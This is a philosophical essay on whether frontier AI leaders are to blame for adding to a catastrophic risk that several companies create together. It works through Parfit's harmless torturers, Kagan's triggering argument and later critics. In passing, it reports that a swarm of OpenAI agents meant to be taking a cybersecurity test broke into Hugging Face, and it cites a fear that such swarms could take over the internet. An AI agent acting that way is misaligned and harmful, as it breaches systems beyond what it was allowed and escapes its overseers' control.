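# Individual moral responsibility for adding to a catastrophic risk that many people cause together

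## The question and the defence it tests

Many serious dangers come from the combined acts of many people, none of whom could produce the danger alone. Moral philosophers have long asked what each person is responsible for in such cases. The leaders of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, are a current example. A chief executive says publicly that the company's product may cause a catastrophe, but keeps building it. A common defence is that stopping alone would do no good because the company's rivals would carry on. The question is whether this defence removes the leader's blame for adding to the risk, reduces it or leaves it intact.

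### What the leaders have said

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading laboratories among the signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Signing did not commit them to any specific action at their own companies.

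For some time, AI developers warned of the danger and kept building, with little tension between the two. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) judged the world "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", but asked only for limited rules until stronger evidence appeared. By June, his company, Anthropic, had shifted its position. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Clark then told CNN that he was in a car with a gas pedal and no brake, as Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that no single lab or company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

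In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that developers might "have to pace the rate of AI development".

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for alarm: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm like the one in July, if more capable, could do catastrophic damage. Within six to twelve months, he feared, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He therefore called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, though not to halt training, and he set out a plan in three steps:

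1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and on its own, but the limits on speed come in the second step, which depends on other companies. Umoh pointed this out two days later in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, and asked what it means to warn of a catastrophe while competing to make the technology more powerful.

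The other leaders agreed with Amodei within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, did so at about eleven in the morning, Altman at half past twelve and Hassabis at seven in the evening. In an interview with *Fortune* the day before, Altman said that a 10% risk of catastrophe was not acceptable, and that neither egos nor "incentives for profit" could get in the way, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that he also told his interviewer that no gamble with humanity is OK, and that he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop altogether. Asked why the leaders did not meet and make a plan together, Altman said he thought that would happen.

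Not everyone took this at face value. Berkowitz notes that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that same night to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic gave its most concrete answer at the end of November, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In *Part 2*, Amodei also described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", and added that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed that nobody could build AI safely.

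The puzzle would disappear if the leaders did not mean their warnings, and talk of extinction were a sales pitch or a bid for favourable regulation. Alexander (2026) makes a good case against this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, pointing out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. That does not prove that every later statement is candid, but it makes the simple version of the charge hard to believe. Sincere leaders could still be wrong about the danger, but what follows assumes without argument that the risk is real. A reader who doubts it can take the inquiry as asking what a leader would be to blame for if the warnings were true.

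### Blame, justification and excuse

To blame someone, as the term is used here, is to hold them open to justified criticism or resentment for what they did. A person can cause harm without deserving blame, as when a driver kills a cyclist because well-maintained brakes failed without warning. A drunk driver who gets home safely has killed nobody but still deserves plenty of blame. The drunk driver is the more useful comparison for AI, because the catastrophe has not happened and may never happen. If leaders are to blame, it is for adding to the risk, and they would still be to blame if the catastrophe never happened.

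A person can also act wrongly without being to blame, and this distinguishes excuses from justifications. A man who smashes a stranger's window to pull a child out of a fire has a justification, a reason that makes the act permissible, so there is nothing to blame him for. If he smashes it because somebody drugged his drink, he still acts wrongly, but he has an excuse, a fact about his situation that lowers or removes his blame.

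The difference between a justification and an excuse affects how the person and others should act. Bystanders may help the rescuer, and anyone else in his position may act as he does. Bystanders should restrain the drugged man if they can, and he should stop as soon as his head clears. Similarly, a leader with a justification for racing may continue with a clear conscience as long as the justification holds. A leader with only an excuse is doing something wrong, must stop once the pressure that excuses it ends, and has good reason to help end that pressure.

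People are usually excused from blame when they lacked knowledge or control, a pairing that goes back to Aristotle. They could not have known that an act was dangerous, or they could not have acted otherwise. Leaders who signed a statement about extinction will find it hard to plead ignorance. Control is less straightforward. Clark's image of the car without a brake conflates control over whether the world gets dangerous AI, which no leader has, with control over a company's own work. Each company can slow its own work, as OpenAI showed when it paused training. Blame requires control over one's own conduct, so being unable to stop AI development elsewhere does not by itself excuse a leader for speeding it up.

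A company acts through a board, officers, investors and staff, but it can also bear responsibility of its own, for instance by paying damages for a decision after everyone who made it has retired. The chief executive's responsibility depends on what that person knew and could do, and is not just a share of the company's. A chief executive might be able to order a pause, argue for one before the board, publish what the company has found, or resign. These powers differ from one leader to the next. Altman speaks as though he could defy his investors. Hassabis chairs one division of Alphabet and is the parent company's chief scientist, and presumably could not halt its AI work on his own. So a finding that a company acts wrongly leaves open how much blame its leader deserves, and the leader is not cleared just because the company made the decision.

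### The collective-action trap

The leaders' position resembles a collective-action trap, in which each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all stopped. In one example, ten families fish the same lake. A family that fishes at full capacity earns an extra £10,000 a year, but the damage to the stock costs each of the ten families, itself included, £2,000. A family therefore comes out £8,000 ahead by fishing at full capacity, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten do so, each earns an extra £10,000 and loses £20,000.

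The two-party version is the prisoner's dilemma. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, applied that name to Anthropic and OpenAI in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. In his view, neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. The race may not have these payoffs, since a leader who expects a catastrophe stands to suffer in it too.

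Being in a trap does not mean that nothing you do matters, though the two are easy to confuse. In the lake example, a family that holds back alone gives up £8,000 but saves its neighbours a total of £18,000.

### Three arguments for carrying on

The leaders' defence contains at least three arguments, often combined in a single sentence. In public, the leaders mostly state the factual premises and leave out the moral ones, so the versions below add the missing premises.

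The **no-difference argument** runs:

1. If my company stopped, its rivals would build the same systems at about the same time.
2. So the risk of catastrophe would be the same whether I stopped or not.
3. Carrying on is wrong on account of that risk only if it makes the risk greater than it would otherwise be.
4. So carrying on is not wrong on account of that risk.

The second premise is the no-difference claim, that the outcome would have been the same whatever this one person did. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if somebody can invent the technology, somebody eventually will. Anthropic's case for coordination, as summarised by Fudan University, rests partly on a weaker claim, that a laboratory that halted alone would fall behind its competitors without achieving its wider safety aims. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, disputes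 even this weaker claim. If the no-difference argument is sound, it counts as a justification. Strictly speaking, it goes further than the defence of the rescuer at the window, who admits to breaking something and gives a reason, because a leader who makes the no-difference argument denies having made anything worse.

The **trap argument** runs:

1. I have no assurance that my rivals would stop if I did.
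2. If I stopped alone, I would lose my company's position and much of what I have built, and the race would go on.
3. Nobody can fairly blame a person for refusing so large a sacrifice when it would achieve so little.
4. So even if carrying on is wrong, I deserve little or no blame for it.

There is plenty of evidence of this pressure. In a letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Quartz reported that Amodei used the word "trap" in January for the trillions of dollars at stake. The trap argument, if sound, is an excuse, because a leader who makes it accepts that stopping would have been right. It would be a justification if "too much to ask" meant that morality never required the sacrifice. The excuse is the more modest reading and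 the easier one to defend, but a leader who offers this excuse is obliged to stop when the others do. Anthropic's research institute has accepted something close to this obligation. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, it expects that the company would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

The **better-with-me argument** runs:

1. Several companies will develop powerful AI whether or not mine takes part.
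2. With my company in the race, the total risk is lower than it would be without it.
3. A person may take part in a dangerous activity if doing so lowers the total danger.
4. So I may carry on.

Anthropic makes this argument. In a passage that Lawfare reproduces, it calls its position "a calculated bet" and says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. In November Amodei wrote that the company's founding idea was to bring the overall risk below what it would be if Anthropic did not exist, chiefly by setting practices that competitors would feel pressure to copy. He granted that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which counts against the second premise, but he thinks the company's record supports the strategy. If the argument is sound, it is a strong justification for racing, because a conscientious person might then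 choose to race even with no pressure from rivals.

A leader cannot use both the no-difference argument and the better-with-me argument about the same outcome, because taking part cannot both leave the risk unchanged and lower it. The "calculated bet" avoids this contradiction by separating whether powerful AI arrives from how safely it arrives. On this view, powerful AI will arrive whatever the company does, but its safety depends on who builds it. This is coherent, but it gives up the broad no-difference claim. A leader who says that careful building can lower the danger has to allow that careless building, or building too fast, can raise it.

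## Parfit's harmless torturers and harms that no single act makes worse

The no-difference argument assumes that the risk makes carrying on wrong only if carrying on increases the risk. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) attacked assumptions of this kind in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts, even if not doing it would have helped nobody. His examples are collective harm cases, in which many acts together do serious harm although no single act seems to make the outcome worse.

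### The two torture cases

In Parfit's case the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim, who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's instrument a thousand times. No victim can feel the effect of a single turn, but by the end each is in severe pain. These torturers plainly act wrongly. It would be a very bad excuse for a torturer to say that no single turn hurt anybody, because he made all thousand turns himself and together they put his victim in agony.

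Parfit then has each torturer press a button once, which turns the switch one notch on all thousand instruments. A thousand torturers press, so every victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers as much as before. But no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse, so Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers.

If one torturer had stayed at home, each victim would have received 999 turns instead of 1,000 and would not have noticed the difference. The same is true of every other torturer. If an act can be wrong only by making somebody worse off, and nobody can be worse off in a way they could never notice, then none of the thousand torturers has done anything wrong, even though a thousand people are in agony. Parfit thinks that each torturer acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days. In both cases the torturers make a million turns between them, a thousand for each victim, and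 the only difference is who turns which switch.

Parfit offers two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by amounts too small to notice. Each Harmless Torturer then adds a tiny amount to the suffering of a thousand people, and the total equals what he used to inflict on one. The other is that the torturers together cause great suffering, and each acts wrongly because he knowingly takes part. This explanation doesn't require unfelt pain. Parfit's principle applies when people would suffer if enough members of a group acted in a certain way, they would suffer most if all the members did, and each member knows this and believes that enough of them will.

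In 1984 Parfit preferred to appeal to what the torturers do together, because of a further case. One morning only one torturer turns up for work. The victims are already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as five hundred turns would produce. He presses the button, knowing that nobody will feel it. Parfit was inclined to think that this man acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed. Because each press has the same effect on an ordinary day, those people cannot object to the ordinary torturers by citing the effects of each press, and must object to what the torturers do together.

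### Mistakes in moral mathematics

Parfit thinks people are tempted to absolve the torturers because of errors in what he calls moral mathematics. He lists five, including ignoring small chances of great harm, which Shelly Kagan addresses in a separate argument. Three others apply directly to the torturers.

People who act together often assume that each of them produced an equal share of the result. Parfit refutes this share-of-the-total view with two rescue cases. In the first, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift that saves them. Five people are available, but one of them, Ann, could instead save ten other people on her own. If she joins, her share is a hundred lives divided by five, or twenty, which is more than ten. On the share view she should therefore join, but the other four could save the miners without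 her, so the ten die unnecessarily. In the second case, only four people are available, so the miners die unless Ann joins, and she could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the joint rescue is only twenty-five, so on the share view she should save the fifty and leave the hundred miners to die.

Ann should instead compare what happens if she joins with what happens if she does not. By that test, joining saves nobody when five people are available and a hundred when only four are. In the second case, the same is true of her three companions, so each of the four saves a hundred lives although there are only a hundred miners. Parfit sees no contradiction in this, since each does it with the help of the others. Likewise, if a hundred people die only because four others all acted, each of the four made a difference of a hundred deaths.

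Ann's test gives an implausible answer in a different case. X and Y shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him by itself. This is called overdetermination, because each of two causes is enough to bring about the outcome without the other. If only one of them had held fire, the victim would still have died, so by Ann's test neither harmed him. If only the effects of a particular act can make it wrong, then neither acted wrongly, which Parfit rightly finds absurd. He answers that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, as X's and Y's acts together killed the man. This principle leaves open whether X or Y individually caused his death, which is a hard question for theories of causation.

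The remaining error is to ignore effects that nobody can perceive. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, terribly thirsty, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which the men will share equally. After a hundred people have poured, each further pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. If unnoticeable effects do not count, the other nine hundred people have no reason to pour, and each man gets a tenth of a pint instead of a whole pint.

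### Who belongs to the group

Each torturer can reply to the principle about sets that his button press made no difference, so it does not belong to the set of acts that did the harm. Nefsky makes this point in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, arguing that if an act plays no significant role in what a group brings about, we cannot show that the person acted wrongly just by citing what the group did.

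Parfit defined the group that does the harm as the smallest group such that the harm would not have happened if all its members had acted differently. This includes X and Y but leaves out, in his example, Fred Astaire, even though the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently. The test also gives sensible results in less obvious cases. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully in a few minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. If Y would have killed him anyway, the man would have lived only if both had acted differently, so the group is X and Y. But suppose Y acts only because the man is already doomed, and his death is an unavoidable side effect of saving somebody else. Then the group is X alone, because Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him.

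The test fails when a group has more members than it needs. If five people stand on the miners' platform and four would be enough, the miners would have died had any two stayed away. Five people make ten such pairs, and nothing singles out one pair as the group that saved the miners. The torturers raise a further difficulty, which Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, credits to Bart Gruzalski and Michael Otsuka. Parfit's conditions require that the victims suffer most when all thousand torturers press their buttons. But if a single press makes no difference, the victims suffer just as much when only 999 press. In 1986 Parfit withdrew his matching principle about benefits and, as Nefsky notes, admitted that his rules of membership left out the acts he was trying to capture.

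Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, doubts that even the pair of shots harms the victim by Parfit's own standard. If X and Y had not both fired, perhaps neither would have, but perhaps one of them still would have, in which case the victim would have died anyway. Petersson suggests that each shot is connected to the death, whether or not it made a difference, because it starts a process that will kill the victim unless something else kills him first. This suggestion suits real cases such as the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland, where each crew could perhaps have said truly that the cod would have vanished even without its catch. The crews need not have shared a plan or organisation, so their fishing itself must be what places them in the group that together caused the collapse. Petersson claims only that those who accept Parfit's principle should understand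 it this way, not that the principle is true.

Spiekermann proposes judging a press by what it might do in combination with other presses. Suppose that a victim always notices two extra presses but never one. Each press then belongs to many pairs that the victim would feel. As long as the other torturers might or might not press, Spiekermann counts pressing as adding to the expected harm, which is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. But if the other 999 have already pressed, he thinks the last press is permissible, because no presses remain for it to combine with.

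### Whether an unfelt pain is a harm

If a person's pain can get worse without their noticing, we can condemn each torturer without deciding who belongs to which group. Parfit uses the wounded men to argue that it can. Suppose that a man's thirst cannot become less painful unless he can notice the change. Then his thirst is at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, and so on for each added pint up to 1,000. If "at least as bad as" is transitive, meaning that it also holds between the last step and the first, a whole pint would relieve his thirst no better than a tenth of a pint.

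That is absurd, so we must reject one of the assumptions. Parfit rejects the assumption that pain cannot change unnoticed, since a person may mind their pain slightly less without being able to tell. Someone who rejects transitivity instead must admit that acts can together make a pain much worse although none of them makes it worse, so the torturers' excuse fails on this view too.

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, accepts Parfit's conclusion but rejects his argument for it. She argues that if people can be wrong about their own pain, we no longer know what we are comparing when we call one pain at least as bad as another. She also finds the torture case too artificial, since people who take in small doses of a dangerous chemical often feel nothing but face a higher probability of disease. Judging acts as sets also makes responsibility hard to assign,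 because a polluter can deny that the other acts needed for harm took place. She cites a case about the drug diethylstilbestrol in which a court in Michigan could not establish which manufacturer's product had injured which victim, so it assessed liability by market share. She proposes counting an increase in risk as a harmful effect of the single act. In the torture case, a torturer who presses the button moves each victim closer to the point at which pain becomes noticeable.

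Much of this does not count against Parfit's argument. He treats it as uncontroversial that a dose of radiation may be the unnoticed cause of a cancer years later. He designed the torture case to test a harder kind of effect, one that consists only of pain and is too small to feel. But Shrader-Frechette is right that such cases are unusual, and her proposal fits the danger from AI better than arguments about pain do, because AI so far poses only a chance of harm.

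### The dispute over counting single acts

The philosopher Frank Jackson held that it is not a mistake to consider only the effects of the particular act, at least for consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. By Petersson's account, Jackson objects that Parfit gives weight to who does the killing. If X holds fire, Y kills the victim alone, and if X fires, they kill him jointly. The outcome is equally bad either way, so who kills the victim should not matter to a consequentialist. Jackson also sees no relevant difference between the two poisonings, since Y benefits someone in both, either by sparing the victim a painful death or by saving another person.

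Ben Eggleston defended Parfit. He argued that Y's act depends on X's in only one of the poisonings, and that the identity of the killer in the shooting can matter to how we judge X's conduct even if it doesn't affect how good the outcome is. He added that Jackson assumes what is in dispute, that a consequentialist may not call an act wrong for belonging to a harmful set. Petersson is unpersuaded by Eggleston's distinction between outcome and conduct, but is inclined to agree that Jackson begs the question.

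*Does Participation Matter?* (Eggleston 2003) finds an inconsistency in Parfit's treatment of people who take part without making a difference. Parfit holds that Ann should save ten people rather than join another rescue that will succeed without her, which Eggleston takes to mean that mere participation counts for nothing. Yet Parfit also holds that X acts wrongly by joining in a killing that will happen without him. Petersson replies that taking part may count for something without counting for a full share of the lives, so that Ann has some reason to join but a much stronger one to save the ten. This reply preserves the principle about sets, but it conflicts with Parfit's claim elsewhere in the book that someone who arrives with a pint when the cart is already full has no moral reason at all to add it.

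### Parfit's change of mind

In *What We Together Do*, a rough, unfinished draft written four years after the book, Parfit (1988) withdrew his claim that people go wrong by ignoring what they do together. "The mistake was mine", he wrote, and he now held that we never need to appeal to joint effects. The draft acknowledges a debt to Jackson.

He now separates what would be right given all the facts from what is right given what a person has reason to believe, and he ties blame to the latter. Given all the facts, X and Y together acted wrongly, but neither did so individually. How far each is to blame depends on what he believed and intended:

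- If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder. On the view of blame that Parfit favours, which looks to intentions and not to luck, each is as guilty as a murderer who succeeds.
- If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each made it likelier that the other would, and so acted wrongly in agreeing.
- If they made no agreement but each was certain that the other would fire, Parfit looks to their motives, such as a wish to shield each other from responsibility for the death. Acting on such motives may deserve blame, depending on the details.

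Parfit has a new argument about the torturers. On a day when they are on holiday, one of them offers his innocent nephew a turn on the machines, explaining that lightning caused a short circuit and left them half-primed. If that is true, the nephew acts alone. If it is false, and half the torturers have come in and pressed their buttons, he acts with them. The nephew adds the same amount of current either way. Parfit cannot see how the objection to pressing could depend on which story is true, so the objection must be to what the press itself does.

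He adds, in a passage that exists only as a summary, that explanations in terms of groups implicitly depend on explanations in terms of single acts. We can only say who is in the group by picking out the people whose acts have real but unfelt effects. The strength of a person's reason also depends on what that one person adds, and the average contribution is misleading whenever it differs from what one more act would add. Thinking about the group is still useful in practice as what C. D. Broad called a "moral microscope". A driver whose exhaust very slightly harms each of a million people may find it easier to take that harm seriously by remembering what all the drivers do together.

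The argument from the nephew is persuasive for anyone who accepts that pain can worsen unnoticed. The reversal is harder to accept in the case of two shooters who are each certain that the other will fire, because it implies that we can criticise only their motives for killing the man. Most people will think that the shooting was wrong too, and the 1984 principle is still the simplest explanation of why.

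### Applying the argument to a handful of companies

Unlike the thousand torturers, who each add almost nothing, the few frontier AI companies each add a lot. For example, the swarm of agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from one of them. No leader of these companies can plausibly claim that their company's contribution is negligible, and in public they do not try to. Most of the argument about unfelt pain is therefore unnecessary here. The two shooters are the closer comparison, although there are a few more companies than shooters and the companies may not cause a catastrophe.

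Parfit's harmless torturers are still a useful comparison when we consider the people at risk. If one more company raises everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe from 9.5% to 10%, nobody feels the change, but it affects billions of people. Parfit is surely right that people's failure to notice an effect doesn't excuse causing it.

An invented example shows where the principle about sets is still needed. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is zero with no company at the frontier, 2% with one, 7% with two, 9% with three, 9.5% with four and 10% with five. If five companies are racing, each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would lower the risk by only half a percentage point. Those five half-points add up to 2.5 points, a quarter of the risk that the companies create together. If we ask only what difference each company makes with the others held fixed, we leave out the remaining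 7.5 points, which we would count if we asked what the companies do together.

Dividing the total into equal shares is no better. Each of the five companies would get a share of two points, four times what its withdrawal would remove. If three of them left, the other two would each get a share of 3.5 points, although if either then withdrew, that would remove five.

What a leader can achieve by stopping therefore depends on what the rivals will do. The later Parfit thinks that if stopping cannot make things worse, and would make them better if enough others stopped, even the slightest chance that they will is reason enough to stop. That no longer holds if stopping alone would be a pointless sacrifice. Leaders say that it would harm the company, and perhaps the world if less careful rivals pull ahead, so they need to judge how likely the others are to stop. But unlike the lightning in the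 nephew's case, rivals can still choose what to do. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all agreed within hours when Amodei called for a slower pace in September. Agreeing in public is easy, but it makes it hard for any of the four to claim to be certain that the rest would keep racing whatever happened.

Even a justified belief that rivals will carry on is not enough to excuse a leader. Under Parfit's principle for the torturers, believing that enough others will press the button is one of the conditions that make pressing it wrong. The belief protects a leader only together with the claim that one more company adds nothing to the danger, since the harm is then no worse when everyone takes part. That claim might be true of one press among a thousand, but it is much less likely to be true of one company among five, and a leader who relies on it should give some evidence.

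The torturers are a poor guide to how much blame an AI leader deserves, because there are other reasons to blame torturers. For that reason, when Parfit turned to blame, he replaced them with drivers in a city like Los Angeles who do not repair the purifiers on their exhausts. AI leaders are more like the drivers, because the danger is a side effect of something they want for other reasons. Parfit also thought that equally wrong acts can deserve different amounts of blame. A bomber who knowingly kills civilians from above the clouds acts just as wrongly as a soldier who kills them with a bayonet, but the soldier shows a worse character and may deserve more blame.

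A leader still cannot divide the blame by the number of companies, because blame has no fixed total. In Parfit's view, two murderers who fire together are not each half as blameworthy as one who fires alone. The Michigan court, by contrast, could split damages among drug manufacturers because damages are a fixed sum.

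## Kagan's argument from the chance of making a difference

Parfit's principle about sets is unnecessary if each act is already objectionable on its own. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks each act is, and unlike Parfit he does not rely on pains too small to feel. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), he accepts that most acts in a collective harm case may change nothing. But people usually cannot tell whether their own act will do harm, and he argues that the chance that it will is enough to condemn it.

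Kagan writes for consequentialists, so he can object to an act only because of the difference it makes. In one imagined case, thousands of factories have chimneys so tall that nobody ever breathes in more than one molecule of poison from any one of them. One molecule makes nobody ill, but thousands do, and each owner can apparently say truthfully that his own factory harms nobody. Kagan could tell the owner to ask what would happen if everybody polluted, or to follow whatever rules would work best if everybody followed them. He rejects both answers because they can forbid an act that does no harm. He also doubts that a duty of the whole group would help, since each owner would still need to know what to do when the group's duty conflicts with his own.

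### The butcher who orders 25 chickens at a time

Kagan distinguishes two ways many acts could together do harm although no single act seems to. In an imperceptible-difference case, each act changes something slightly, such as the current in a torture machine, but nobody can feel the change. In a triggering case, most acts change nothing, but one act crosses an unknown threshold and sets off the harm. In a fishing village, for instance, the stock may recover if a few anglers each take one fish too many, but at some point taking one more fish makes the population crash.

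Kagan's main example of triggering is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who buys the seventh chicken has no effect on the order, but the one who buys the twenty-fifth causes a farm to raise and kill 25 more. Customers don't know how many the butcher has sold, so each has a 1 in 25 chance of making 25 birds suffer. The expected harm is one bird's suffering, just as if the butcher ordered a replacement after every sale. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than a customer enjoys eating it, so buying one has bad expected results on balance. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because with crates of 100 the chance falls to 1 in 100 but the number of birds rises to 100.

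Kagan then corrects this account, because whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on the customer's place in the queue. Suppose that 67 people buy chickens today. The fiftieth sets off the second order, but if she had walked past, the next customer would have set it off instead. None of the 67 purchases makes a difference. If exactly 50 people had bought chickens, each purchase would have made a difference, since the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any of them had stayed away. A purchase therefore makes a difference only if the day's total is a multiple of 25, and without special information the chance of that is again 1 in 25.

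The general formula covers n people who all do the same thing. Let B be the size of the total harm and g the total benefit, which they share equally. Each person gains g/n for certain and has a 1/n chance of setting off the whole harm, so the expected value of one act is

(1/n)(g/n − B) + ((n − 1)/n)(g/n) = (g − B)/n

This is negative whenever B is greater than g. Suppose 100 anglers would each gain £10 from an extra fish, and a crash would cost the village £5,000. An angler who takes an extra fish gains £10 and adds £50 of expected harm, so the expected value of taking it is −£40.

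The expected harm of £50 matches an equal share of the damage only because each angler has a 1 in 100 chance of causing the crash. If an angler learned that the stock was nowhere near crashing, the expected harm of taking a fish would fall towards zero, while an equal share would still be £50. Parfit refuted counting harm by equal shares, and Kagan also rejects it.

Kagan therefore accepts that if you knew your purchase would make no difference, a consequentialist would have no objection to it, apart from the example you might set to others. You would know this if a reliable caller told you that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens today.

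### Very small chances

None of this will persuade people who think that they may ignore chances below a certain size. Parfit had argued against them in *Correspondence* (1981), a letter to a philosophy journal, and repeated the argument in *Reasons and Persons*. One estimate put the chance that a single vote in a large, closely fought American state would decide a presidential election at one in 100 million, but the result would affect 200 million Americans. The expected benefit of the vote is therefore twice the average benefit to each American of electing the better candidate (200 million divided by 100 million). For someone who gives everybody's interests equal weight, voting is worthwhile if the average American would gain more than half as much as the voter loses by voting.

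Parfit's other example is closer to the danger from AI. He allows that a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person may not be worth thinking about. But a nuclear engineer who ignored the same chance of killing a million people would clearly be doing something wrong. Small risks also add up when people take them often. Suppose that 100 reactors each have 1,000 parts, and that each part has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. Over ten days, the chance of at least one such failure is about 63%.

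Parfit concluded that no chance is too small to count when the stakes are very high. Without some limit, this view has strange implications. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use the term "recklessness" for the view that a large enough prize makes any gamble better than any sure gain, however unlikely the prize is. Someone who held this view about years of happy life would give up a certain hundred years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast number, and would almost certainly die at once. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses the opposite policy of ignoring possibilities that are improbable enough. AI leaders do not need to settle this dispute, because they do not describe the danger as one in a trillion. In September, Altman called a 10% risk unacceptable.

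### Whether every collective harm has a trigger

The formula does not help in a pure case of imperceptible difference, where one act has no chance of making a difference that matters. Kagan answers that such cases are impossible.

Kagan imagines a victim wired to a thousand switches, each of which supposedly adds too little current to feel. With every switch off, the victim says that he is not in pain. If no switch made a difference to how he feels, he would give the same answer after each one was turned on, and would still deny being in pain with all thousand on, when he is in agony. So at least one switch must change how he feels. The change may be slight. He might, for example, report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. He might not notice the change when comparing two neighbouring settings directly, yet notice that one of them feels different from no current and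 the other does not. On this view, all collective harm cases are triggering cases, though some have many small triggers instead of one large one.

Nefsky replied the same year in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*. One of her objections, as Hedden reports in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, is that a victim's words are an unreliable guide to how he feels, because damage to his body could change what he is disposed to say without changing the pain. She also thinks Kagan dismisses the sorites paradox too quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) illustrates the paradox with a heap of wheat. One grain is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, yet heaps exist. Nefsky suggests that a fish stock may likewise have no sharp boundary between being able to replenish itself and being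 unable to, in which case no particular fish triggers the crash.

Chappell (2013) answers in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* that only the description is vague. Fish have a definite number of offspring, however we define a healthy stock, and near the blurred boundary of "healthy" each fish taken, or every few, makes the stock's prospects a little worse. Nefsky's case of a voltage meter is harder. The meter shows only whole kilovolts, and somebody raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. Close to one kilovolt, a chance disturbance can change the reading, so the latest increase may not be what changed it. Chappell grants this but points out that there is still some lowest voltage at which the reading would have changed, given the disturbance. Some earlier increase was therefore needed, even if nobody can say which.

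Hedden's own argument relies on transitivity, like Parfit's argument about the wounded men, and does not depend on the victim's reports. A series of pains cannot start mild and end in agony if each is exactly as bad as the one before, so at least one switch must make the pain worse, whether or not the victim can tell. Hedden adds that some animals may be unable to compare their own pains, and that it would be absurd to conclude that severe pain is no worse for them than slight pain.

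This argument is better than Kagan's, but it gives up his hope of showing that somebody always makes a difference the victim can feel. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that the leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every collective harm case, though not a perceptible one. Someone who thinks that only perceptible differences matter can accept all these thresholds and still deny that crossing one does any harm.

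Hedden also finds an exception to the claim that all such cases have triggers. Suppose each switch makes the pain slightly stronger but also changes its kind, from throbbing to burning and back. Each pain may be neither better nor worse than the one before, nor exactly as bad, because the two kinds cannot be compared so finely. Then no single switch makes things worse, although a thousand together do. Hedden shows that this need not excuse anyone who presses. If you have no idea how many others will press, pressing replaces a 1/n chance of the best outcome with a 1/n chance of the worst, and leaves the chance of each outcome in between unchanged.

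The disagreement about probabilities is more relevant to an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, since in that case nobody needs to settle where a mild pain ends or how burning compares with throbbing.

### What a person knows about the threshold

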